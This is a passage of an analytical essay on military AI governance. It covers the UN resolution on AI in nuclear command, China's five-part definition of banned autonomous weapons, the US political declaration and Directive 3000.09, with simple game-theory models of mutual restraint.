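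China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers, according to Mennesson and Harjani. Its objection to a Japanese resolution the day before the vote may also help explain its abstention. China objected on the grounds that some countries were trying to turn nuclear transparency into a uniform standard, and said that such measures should be voluntary and take account of the different sizes of nuclear forces. A call to publish nuclear doctrines would probably raise the same concern, even if China had no intention of letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. Pakistan also complained that the AI resolution overlooked differences in how nuclear powers manage these systems and what they disclose about them, and it wanted the text to cover risks from AI beyond NC3.

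Some states without nuclear weapons also had doubts. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition while the nuclear powers "still elected to turn their back". Zimbabwe (2025) supported the resolution on the understanding that calling for human control did not authorise anyone to use nuclear weapons.

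The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects the American vote with Trump's call for "global dominance in artificial intelligence". Acheson (2025) reports in *Tech Won't Save Us* that the United States told the committee it rejected all attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. In 2025 it also voted against a general resolution on military AI that it had supported in 2024.

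But this explanation does not work for Britain and France, which opposed the nuclear resolution even though neither was among the five states that opposed the general one. Like Russia and the United States, they have nuclear weapons. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear powers wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. This would also explain why Mexico's concessions didn't persuade them, since a milder text would still have established that the Assembly may tell nuclear powers how to run their command systems.

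Resolution 80/23 kept the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. In the First Committee that October, India said that AI in nuclear command raised "real questions" and that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). India supported this narrower principle even though it had abstained on the broad demand.

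### Is the danger overstated?

Switzerland voted for the resolution but thought one paragraph might exaggerate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. It added that the paragraph seemed to confuse the risks of AI with those of digital systems in general, such as malfunctions and intrusions. The false alarm of 1983 supports the second point, because it came from a system without AI in the modern sense. A sceptic can add that a bad assessment leads to a launch only if officers pass it on and a leader believes it and gives the order.

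AI could also make false alarms less likely. A model better at distinguishing rocket exhaust from sunlight would have spared Petrov his decision. Switzerland and Australia, which voted for the resolution, wanted it to include more about how AI might reduce nuclear risks. Mexico, by contrast, is quoted by Acheson as warning against "a narrative of the benefits of artificial intelligence for military purposes", because talk of efficiency encourages more efficient militarisation instead of prevention.

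The most serious reply to the sceptics is that AI could further reduce the time available for decisions. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take half as long or less. Resolution 80/23 warns that AI could leave even shorter "action and response windows". Mennesson and Harjani agree, and fear this would leave less room for deliberation and diplomacy.

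Leaders may lose the time that AI saves them. Software that analyses a warning in one minute instead of five should give them four more minutes to think, but a government that believes its rival can now plan and order a strike faster will want to be able to respond faster too. Military planners may then build the quick analysis into their timetable and expect a decision sooner. In that case AI would have made the situation more dangerous even if every system worked as its designers intended.

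AI's effect on how much time leaders have to decide matters more if a country needs to respond quickly. A government whose submarines would survive an attack can wait to see whether the missiles are real, while one that plans to launch its missiles before the enemy's arrive cannot. Changing that plan might do more good than any rule about AI. Since 1998, India has proposed something similar in an annual UN resolution that calls for taking nuclear weapons off high alert. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether AI has given leaders more time or less because nuclear powers, as Mennesson and Harjani observe, have consistently been reluctant to disclose details of these systems.

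### Would each state have held back anyway?

None of the pledges in the table to keep people in charge of launch depends on what other governments do. The United States, Britain and France promised human control more than two years before China said anything comparable about nuclear weapons, and they did not threaten to withdraw the promise if China stayed silent. The Trump administration renewed the American promise in 2026 while rejecting a UN resolution on the same subject. If governments kept people in charge only because their rivals did, one would expect them to attach conditions, so this looks much more like harmony, in which each state holds back whatever its rival does, than like a bargain.

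Dean's appeal to China and Russia is compatible with this. A country that would never automate its own launch decisions still has reason to care whether its rival does, because the rival's system could fire at it by mistake. The Lima statement may therefore have given both governments a little reassurance without changing what either intended to do. It would be better evidence of a wish for mutual restraint if either government had made a concession, such as revealing how its safeguards work or accepting a limit on AI in early warning, but neither did.

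Not every nuclear power will necessarily want this restraint, though. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter to make retaliation possible even if an American strike had killed the leadership. By most accounts it left the final step to officers in a bunker, but it shows that a government afraid of losing its leaders can see an advantage in a launch process that doesn't need them. North Korea has a similar fear. Its 2022 nuclear law provides for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers its command system. "Automatic" may only mean that officers would already have their orders. Even so, North Korea is not among the states whose pledges the Arms Control Association lists, and it voted against resolution 80/23.

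Before the launch decision, the incentives are quite different. A country benefits from better early warning even if its rival has it too. In the previous section's model, suppose AI in early warning has a benefit B of 4, an extra edge A of 1, a danger of 1 if one side uses it and 2 if both do, and a loss L of 1 from being behind. Mutual restraint is still worth 0. Leading is then worth 4, both going ahead 2, and falling behind −2. These values, invented like the earlier ones, produce deadlock, in which the government would rather have AI on both sides than on neither. If the dangers rose to 3 and 6, leading would be worth 2, both going ahead −2, and falling behind −4, producing a prisoner's dilemma.

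So Washington and Beijing could sincerely agree on who gives the launch order and still have no interest in limiting the software that advises that person. Their conduct is consistent with this. The American, British and French complaint that the benefits of AI were neglected also suggests it, though one sentence in an explanation of vote is weak evidence. If early warning is actually a prisoner's dilemma, both governments would gain from a limit, but enforcing it would require inspecting some of their most secret systems.

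Governments may have more room to cooperate on making these systems reliable. A false alarm in a Chinese command post could kill Americans, so the United States has some interest in China's warning software working well, just as it once did in Soviet weapons having good locks. Helping a rival with early warning is more delicate than helping it with locks, because the same sensors and software would also help it respond to a real American attack.

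## China's definition of the autonomous weapons it would ban

In April 2018 China told the other parties to the CCW that it wanted to negotiate a ban on using "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems", as Kania reports in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). By then the United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom had all explicitly rejected proposals to ban autonomous weapons. An offer to give up autonomous weapons would be better evidence that China wants mutual restraint than a promise about nuclear launch, because autonomous weapons may win battles. The strength of that evidence depends on which weapons the ban would cover.

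### How China arrived at its definition

In 2016, China objected to autonomous weapons in general. Its *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) expressed doubt that such weapons could tell soldiers from civilians. It said that they could not weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, as proportionality requires, and warned that they would make wars cheaper and more frequent. China argued that national reviews of new weapons would not solve these problems because the reviews vary between countries and are not binding. It therefore supported a binding treaty like the CCW's 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, but wanted states to agree first on what an autonomous weapon was.

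In an April 2018 working paper, China proposed five features that characterise lethal autonomous weapons systems. Kania notes that the paper did not repeat China's earlier support for a binding treaty, although Chinese delegates called for a ban a few days later. The delegates stressed that the ban would apply only to use, so armies could still develop and stockpile the weapons.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) used the same five features to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which China wanted states to prohibit. In 2018, China had used them to define LAWS, so a weapon that lacked any one of them did not count as a LAWS. The 2022 paper also introduced a category of "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which states would regulate, so a weapon that lacked one of the features could now come under some rules.

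China's *Working paper* (November 2025) mentions neither the five features nor the two categories. Much of it concerns landmine clearance, and its comments on autonomous weapons mostly endorse the CCW as the place to discuss them. China probably hasn't dropped the definition, though. In October 2025, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said states should agree on how to characterise the weapons and on the scope of any rules before negotiating a treaty. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), an article by Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, finds the same threshold for a ban in China's contributions to the 2025 talks as in the 2022 paper.

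### The five characteristics

**Lethality** means that the weapon carries enough explosive to kill, or can kill by some other means. This test excludes reconnaissance drones, however autonomous they are. China justified this in 2022 by arguing that autonomy raises no humanitarian concern outside the "killing chain", the steps from observing a target to attacking it. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) lists the United States, Russia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine among the other states that wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the CCW talks. Their opponents replied that the laws of war do not divide weapons into lethal and non-lethal ones, and that a weapon can do great harm without killing anyone.

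**Autonomy** means "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task". How many weapons qualify depends on when the task begins. If it includes the decision to launch, hardly any do, because a person normally makes that decision. If it begins after launch, many more could qualify, but one human act along the way might still disqualify them. Kania concludes that even limited human involvement would exclude a weapon from the definition.

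In 2016 China called "meaningful human control", the phrase many campaigners prefer, too vague to describe what people must do. This makes it hard to accept Mako's summary that China has clearly and consistently favoured meaningful human control. China does say that weapons should stay under human control, but its own definition leaves unclear how much.

**Impossibility of termination** means that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, so a weapon with a working off switch would not be banned. Many ordinary weapons would meet this criterion, since a gunner can't call back an artillery shell. But a shell lands within a minute or so, while an autonomous weapon might keep searching for targets for hours after the reason for the attack has disappeared.

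**Indiscriminate killing** means that the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". This seems to describe a machine that is not designed to choose between targets. China's wording does not clearly cover a machine that is designed to attack only soldiers but often mistakes farmers for them. Mako worries about such a machine, because software that recognises targets well on a test range may fail in a crowded town.

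**Evolution** means that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations". China does not say whose expectations count. A drone that learns during a battle to recognise tanks under camouflage netting might surprise the officer who launched it but not its designers. China asked for more specific criteria on both evolution and autonomy, so it accepted that these two tests were unfinished.

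### Must a weapon have all five?

China's 2022 paper says the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon should "include but not limited to" the five it lists. This could mean that a weapon might be unacceptable because of some other feature, or because of only two or three of the five. But the wording could also make the ban narrower. If an unacceptable weapon must have all five characteristics and possibly others, even a weapon with all five might not be banned.

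The next paragraph of the paper calls for a ban on weapons with "all of the five characteristics". This wording does not strictly exclude a ban on weapons with only four, but most analysts take it to mean that a weapon must have all five to fall under the ban, and Chinese diplomats have endorsed this reading. *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* (Acheson, 2022) describes an exchange in Geneva in July 2022 at the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which conducts the CCW's talks on these weapons. Canada worried that the emphasis on lethality could allow non-lethal weapons. China replied that the five characteristics had to be taken together, so it saw no problem in including lethality.

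This reply confirms Canada's worry. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, one that lacks lethality falls outside the ban even if it has the other four. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, and a ban that requires all five covers only one of them. A ban on any weapon with at least one of the features would cover 31, but few states would want that either, since it would include every weapon that can kill.

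The fourth characteristic further narrows the ban's practical effect because the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. Boulanin reports in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* that, in all ten proposals submitted to the GGE in 2022, states accepted that autonomous weapons unable to comply with those laws are in effect prohibited. A weapon that kills regardless of its target cannot comply, so China's ban would cover only weapons that armies already may not lawfully use, although a treaty that named them might make the prohibition clearer.

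China considers a weapon acceptable only if it is always under human control, is reliable, complies with the laws of war, and lets people suspend it at any time. A weapon that nobody can stop, but that chooses its targets carefully and never learns, is neither acceptable nor covered by the ban, and China does not say what should happen to it.

China also doesn't propose common rules for the autonomous weapons it considers acceptable. It wants states to train the people who develop and use them, show restraint in research, and apply stricter rules to some systems than to others, but each country would decide on its own measures. This is hard to reconcile with China's 2016 argument that national reviews were inadequate because they varied and had no binding force. Mako says China discloses little about how it reviews new weapons, and makes the same complaint about the other major powers.

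### A loitering munition put to the tests

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Such a drone could search for armoured vehicles and attack them without human approval, while an operator watches it on a screen and can call it back.

| Characteristic | The munition | Does it meet the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries an explosive warhead | Yes |
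| No human intervention | It picks its own target, but an operator can step in | Arguably not |
| No way to stop it | The operator can recall it | No |
| Indiscriminate killing | It attacks only what looks like an armoured vehicle | No |
| Evolution | Its software does not change during the mission | No |

The munition clearly meets only one of the five tests, so China's ban would not cover it. It also fits the description of an acceptable weapon if the operator counts as controlling it. Its owner would still have to show that it was reliable and lawful, but the owner would be the main judge of that. Mako similarly concludes that China's approach is closer to having a human "on the loop" than to requiring a person to approve each target.

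The operator may have little control in practice. Someone in charge of fifty of these munitions could have the power to recall any of them but no realistic chance of noticing which one had misidentified a bus as a troop carrier. Nobody would have had to approve the attack on the bus beforehand.

Suppose the enemy jams the radio link. The operator can no longer see what the munition is doing or recall it. The munition now meets the first three tests, but it still looks for a particular kind of target and does not learn, so the ban would not cover it. It also no longer meets China's criteria for an acceptable weapon, because nobody can suspend it. This case matters because jamming is one of the main reasons an army would want a munition that can finish its mission alone.

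In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended a different ban, which would cover autonomous weapons that target people, as Boulanin notes, and those whose effects their users cannot adequately predict. It wanted limits on the rest, including on where and for how long they operate. Under these rules, an army could use the munition against tanks in a restricted area, with an operator supervising. If the army changed the target profile from tanks to foot soldiers, the munition would become illegal, even with a perfect radio link. China's definition would treat the two versions alike, since both are lethal and can be recalled.

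Comparing China's five tests with every broader definition in the talks would be unfair, because some of these definitions only set out which weapons the talks are about. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft the experts were negotiating, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The imaginary munition fits that description, but this doesn't make it illegal. According to Varella, supporters of a broad description stressed in September 2025 that the draft dealt with prohibitions separately.

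China eventually allowed a broad description. The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as the chair later told a United Nations meeting. In an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the chair explains that the working description depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose. China could therefore accept talks about weapons like the munition, at least while the report left open whether a treaty would follow.

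### The case for China's definition

Chinese delegates dispute that the definition is narrow. *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) reports that some of them said rapid progress could soon lead to weapons with no human oversight, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. If they are right, a ban would prevent weapons that a rival might otherwise build.

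This is a reasonable defence of the autonomy test, but it doesn't explain why states should ban a weapon without human oversight only if it is also unstoppable, indiscriminate and able to develop beyond its design. If the delegates fear American drones that hunt Chinese soldiers without supervision, the ban they have proposed would not protect them, because China's definition excludes any drone with an off switch.

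China also made a practical argument in 2022, warning that widening the talks would increase disagreement among states and make it harder to achieve anything. It added that autonomy at one step of the killing chain does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate, and that a general ban could weaken a country's legitimate defences. A treaty that the major military powers join and obey might do more good than a stricter one they ignore, but only if it forbids something they might otherwise do.

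China cites as a precedent the 1995 protocol that bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The protocol is narrow, since armies may still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, but joining it meant China had to give up a weapon that existed. In 1995 Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, was offering for sale a laser that could blind people. The ban also relies on one fairly recognisable design purpose, whereas a lawyer applying China's definition of autonomous weapons would have to prove five things, including that a machine had learned more than people expected.

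### What the Chinese military wants

On 13 April 2018, the same day that Chinese diplomats called for a ban, the Chinese air force released details of a contest to evaluate fully autonomous swarms of drones. Kania describes both announcements and reports that the military was also working on AI for electronic warfare and for helping commanders make decisions. Her account dates from 2018, so it is a poor guide to the current state of these programmes. In September 2025, the army paraded uncrewed aircraft, ground robots and underwater vehicles through Beijing, but a parade cannot show how much the machines do without an operator.

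The military's vocabulary also differs from the diplomats'. Kania quotes a Chinese military dictionary from 2011 that defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The loitering munition fits this definition well. But any weapon that worked as the dictionary describes would escape the ban, because a weapon that distinguishes its targets does not kill regardless of what they are, and so does not meet the fourth test for an unacceptable weapon. Kania cautions that military thinking has changed since the dictionary was published.

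Still, Kania thought the Chinese army was unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons, partly because the technology was unreliable and partly because Chinese commanders prize central control and hesitate to give even their own subordinates much freedom. The army also serves the Communist Party, which has its own reasons to dislike unpredictable software. Kania mentions a Chinese chatbot that went offline after it answered "No" when a user asked whether it loved the party.

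Kania suggests that China, in campaigning against weapons it did not want itself, may have hoped to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, where public opinion about "killer robots" matters more. She points out that the Chinese military treats international law partly as a means of restricting its opponents. In Qiao-Franco and Bode's account, Chinese diplomats, soldiers, scientists and businesses have competing practices, which pull the country's position in different directions. A position that emerged this way could be ambiguous without anyone having planned it. Inferring a single preference ranking from it would also be risky, because the diplomats who want a treaty and the officers who want swarms may rank the outcomes differently.

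### What China would be giving up

A weapon with all five characteristics would be almost useless to a commander. It might kill his own soldiers, and he could not predict what it would do or stop it if the enemy surrendered or a ceasefire began. In the model used earlier, the benefit B and the edge A would be close to zero, and the danger r would be large. A government would refuse to build such a weapon even if its rival had one, so the pattern is harmony. China loses nothing by proposing this ban, so the proposal is weak evidence that it would make a sacrifice for mutual restraint.

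The recallable loitering munition is more like the prisoner's dilemma in the earlier table. China's definition permits this weapon, along with most others an army might want. The definition does not show whether China would accept a limit on these weapons if its rivals did too, or would prefer that everyone build them.

Some evidence suggests that China also sees a danger in useful weapons. In 2016 it warned that autonomous weapons would make wars cheaper and more frequent, a concern that applies even to weapons people can stop. Its insistence on banning only their use does not prove bad faith, since even a government that wants mutual restraint may prepare for a rival to cheat.

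In the 2022 paper, China urged the GGE to distinguish autonomous weapons that attack people from those that attack equipment, as part of a request that the experts clarify their basic concepts. It did not propose banning weapons that attack people, which would have matched part of the Red Cross proposal. Such a proposal would have been more revealing, because the ban might have constrained the Chinese army.

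## The US political declaration on military AI and US weapons policy

The United States drew up a list of good practices for all military AI, whereas China proposed banning a narrow class of weapons. Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's most senior arms control official, launched the US list in The Hague on 16 February 2023 as the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The Independent reported her saying that its non-binding guidelines could be "a focal point for international cooperation". Several of the practices were already Pentagon policy, so the declaration is decent evidence of how the US government wanted armies to handle AI, but poor evidence of what it would give up in return for Chinese restraint.

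### From twelve points to ten

The February version of the declaration had twelve points, listed in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The final version, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), came out in November with ten measures.

One of the twelve points repeated the promise of human control over nuclear use that the United States, Britain and France had made in 2022. The November version does not mention nuclear weapons, and the US government does not appear to have said why. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, attributes the change to the many signatories that did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons. A rule about who may order a nuclear strike can seem to accept that such strikes are permissible. If Depp is right, the point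 was removed because other governments objected and not because the United States changed its mind, which fits with its repeating the promise elsewhere.

The table compares the two texts on the points where they differ most.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use | Human control of all critical actions | No mention |
| Human judgement | Staff take appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Staff take appropriate care |
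| Switching off | States design systems so that people or safeguards can deactivate them if they misbehave | Deactivation is one example of an appropriate safeguard |
| Exports | States discuss how to apply the practices to military AI they export | No mention |
| Training | Staff understand what a system can and cannot do | Staff also learn to avoid trusting it too much |
| Civilians | No separate point | States consider using AI to protect civilians better |

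The change to the off-switch provision matters most for autonomous weapons. Under the February wording, a drone that nobody could deactivate after it lost its radio link would have been hard to defend. Under the November wording, its owner could choose another safeguard, such as a timer that destroys the drone after twenty minutes. Such a safeguard can work well without human involvement. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) gives the example of space rockets whose software detects a fault and blows up the rocket faster than a person could.

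### What endorsing governments promise

A government that followed the declaration would have lawyers check that its army could lawfully use the loitering munition from the earlier example, which hunts for armoured vehicles. Senior officials would oversee its development and deployment, because mistakes could have serious consequences. Engineers would define what the munition is for and test it for that purpose throughout its life. If its software kept learning in service, they would also check that the learning had not damaged any safety features.

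The operators would then learn the munition's limits. The November text mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking. The army would also need a way to respond if the munition behaved in unintended ways. Even with all these measures in place, the munition could still select and destroy vehicles without anyone's approval.

The declaration does not ban any weapons and, unlike China's proposal, does not define a class of unacceptable ones. Steene, who worked on it at the Pentagon, and Jenks stress that it adds no obligations under international law. According to a US fact sheet they quote, one of the declaration's goals is to preserve states' ability to develop and use military AI.

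The declaration also does not provide for verification. Each government is supposed to make its AI systems auditable by its own defence staff, but Steene and Jenks explain that outsiders need not be able to audit them. Governments also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but they decide what is appropriate.

The declaration covers military uses of AI from intelligence analysis to payroll, which makes it broader in scope than a weapons treaty. It includes decision-support software that might mislead a commander about what an enemy is doing. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not normally apply to such software, since a person still decides whether to attack.

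### Who endorsed it and where it stands now

Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. By mid-November there were 45, and Wang noted in the South China Morning Post that China was not among them. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports 54 endorsements by March 2024, when the endorsing states met and planned three working groups. Nordot, a Japanese news platform, cites the State Department's Paul Dean as saying that neither China nor Russia had joined. In October 2024, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said close to 60 states had endorsed it, according to DefenseScoop (2024).

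The number of countries that have endorsed the declaration is a poor measure of how much military AI it covers. The list published by the U.S. State Department (2023) includes Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but also San Marino, whose armed forces are largely ceremonial. China and Russia are not on the list, so the declaration mostly commits countries friendly to the United States to practices it recommends.

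The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn from the declaration or reaffirmed it. Trump's main order on military AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), does not mention it. The order rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. That guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove people from actions critical to a president's nuclear decision. The Trump administration had repeated the promise of human control a month earlier, so rescinding the guidance probably doesn't mean it wants to automate nuclear launch.

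At a 2026 summit in A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles on military AI, but the United States and China did not, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command, which resemble parts of the American declaration. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves compared with their adversaries. The American declaration may still be formally in force, but the United States no longer seems interested in promoting it.

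### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon set its internal rules in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, about three weeks before Jenkins launched the declaration. The original directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, closely resembles the one in the 2025 draft from the CCW talks.

The current version of the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and American diplomats have explained that the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances. A commander can exercise judgment well before an attack, for instance by releasing a loitering munition only over desert where no civilian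 vehicles are moving. American policy therefore does not require a human in the loop for conventional weapons, although officials sometimes speak as if it did.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the design. Before the armed forces field the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research. The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this review:

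- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks by destroying equipment;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as some kinds of electronic jamming, against equipment.

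The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review when a military need is urgent, but not the legal review.

The loitering munition would need both reviews if it chose which tanks to attack. If an operator selected the tank and the munition only homed in on it, it would count as semi-autonomous and need neither. The 2023 revision added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. Breaking Defense, a military news site, quotes weapons researcher Zachary Kallenborn as saying that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog, since a robot that shoots at equipment to protect itself no longer needs a senior review.

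The directive sets out a process for approving autonomous weapons and does not prohibit any of them. The process could still restrain the military if reviewers often rejected weapons. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever stopped one.

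### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year afterwards. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December. The order required the update to respect the chain of command and fit the administration's policy of adopting AI faster. That policy also calls for reliable, controllable AI and rigorous testing. A revision could therefore speed up the paperwork with or without weakening the safeguards.

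Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later with concerns about the second possibility. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise human judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, thinks a more basic problem is that people don't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

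That disagreement makes official assurances hard to interpret. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Yet the navy has had Phalanx guns for decades, and in automatic mode these can detect and shoot at an incoming missile without further human input. They are supervised autonomous weapons by the directive's definition, but the official presumably did not count them as AI.

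The official was responding to questions about a new version of the US military's targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon had approved in April without announcing it. According to the doctrine, people currently initiate actions, but in future AI may do so while people monitor it. It says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and says that clear ethical guidelines are needed, but does not supply them. Its chapter about the future shows that American planners want to keep the option of such weapons, though it is not a decision to buy them.

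### Drones and the Autonomous Warfare Command

American drone programmes have grown under both parties. In August 2023, between the two versions of the declaration, Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's advantage in numbers. In January 2026, Hegseth promised an "AI-first warfighting force". Shephard Media's *US pledges to become "AI-first warfighting force"* describes one of his projects, Swarm Forge, as a competition to find and expand new ways of fighting with and against AI.

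On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command led by a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command and the first new one since Space Command in 2019. Each armed service would also form its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

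The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that gives the Pentagon until 7 January 2027 to propose a commander to Trump. The command is to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate some of his existing powers if Congress does not act.

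The command is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons than its name suggests. Its official mission is to build and sustain cheap "unmanned capabilities", and an uncrewed drone is not autonomous if a remote pilot selects its targets. The Straits Times cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, and many of those drones have a remote pilot. Still, once an army has many drones, jamming and a shortage of pilots give it strong reasons to let them operate without one.

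Hegseth has also been speeding up approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. In a September 2026 memo, he told lawyers to finish reviewing such weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also told commanders to weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapons. These instructions don't contradict the declaration, which calls for legal reviews but doesn't say how long they should take. Defences against drones mostly attack equipment, so mistakes may do less harm than with weapons that attack people.

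### The dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered a policy that would require suppliers of AI models to accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, refused to remove contract terms that barred the military from using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

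Trump's June order turned the principle into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military relies on, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the order's policies, though they may grant temporary exceptions.

The contract dispute shows that Washington rejects unilateral restraint that it did not choose, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Washington would accept the same limit in a treaty that also bound China. A limit in an American company's contract applies only to the United States. Of the four outcomes, accepting it could lead to the one in which the United States holds back while China goes ahead, which a government in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game would also refuse. The Pentagon may also have objected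 mainly to a private company deciding what the military can do, whatever the limit was. The dispute therefore doesn't establish that the Pentagon wants autonomous weapons and would reject any limit on them.

### Safe conduct or a cheap norm

Critics can argue that the declaration let Washington set norms without giving anything up. Steene and Jenks cite Directive 3000.09's senior reviews as an example of the oversight the declaration recommends, and write that the declaration's measure on bias is based on one of the Pentagon's own ethical principles. A government concedes nothing by recommending what it already does, and it may even gain an advantage if rivals have to slow down to meet its standards, or if a list of good practices makes a ban seem less urgent. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) welcomed the declaration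 as a positive signal but called it an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons. Even Depp's friendly commentary, on the website of the think tank CNAS (2024), calls it an American "attempt to set the tone for the debate".

Defenders answer that the declaration was only meant as a start. Lauren Kahn, a researcher on military technology, defended it in DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* as a basis for later agreements. Its non-binding form also helped it spread quickly. Nearly 60 governments endorsed it in under two years, while the CCW talks have yet to produce a treaty. According to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), American officials hoped to define irresponsible behaviour in much more detail than statements from international summits did.

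They could add that a country can sincerely support a practice even if it requires nothing extra of that country. A country that is already careful still benefits when its rivals are careful too, as with nuclear launch.

The two readings are compatible, since a government can sincerely want everyone to behave safely and also prefer rules that it already follows. In the model from earlier, this preference might depend on circumstances. Here "holding back" means testing AI weapons properly before fielding them, and "going ahead" means rushing them out. In peacetime, suppose B is 0, A is 1, r is 4, R is 6 and L is 1. If both governments test properly, the outcome is worth 0, while rushing alone is worth −3. If the rival rushes, continuing to test is worth −5 and rushing too is worth −6. Testing is better whatever the rival does, so this is harmony and the lack of verification does no harm. A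 shared list can still help armies that want to test but do not know how.

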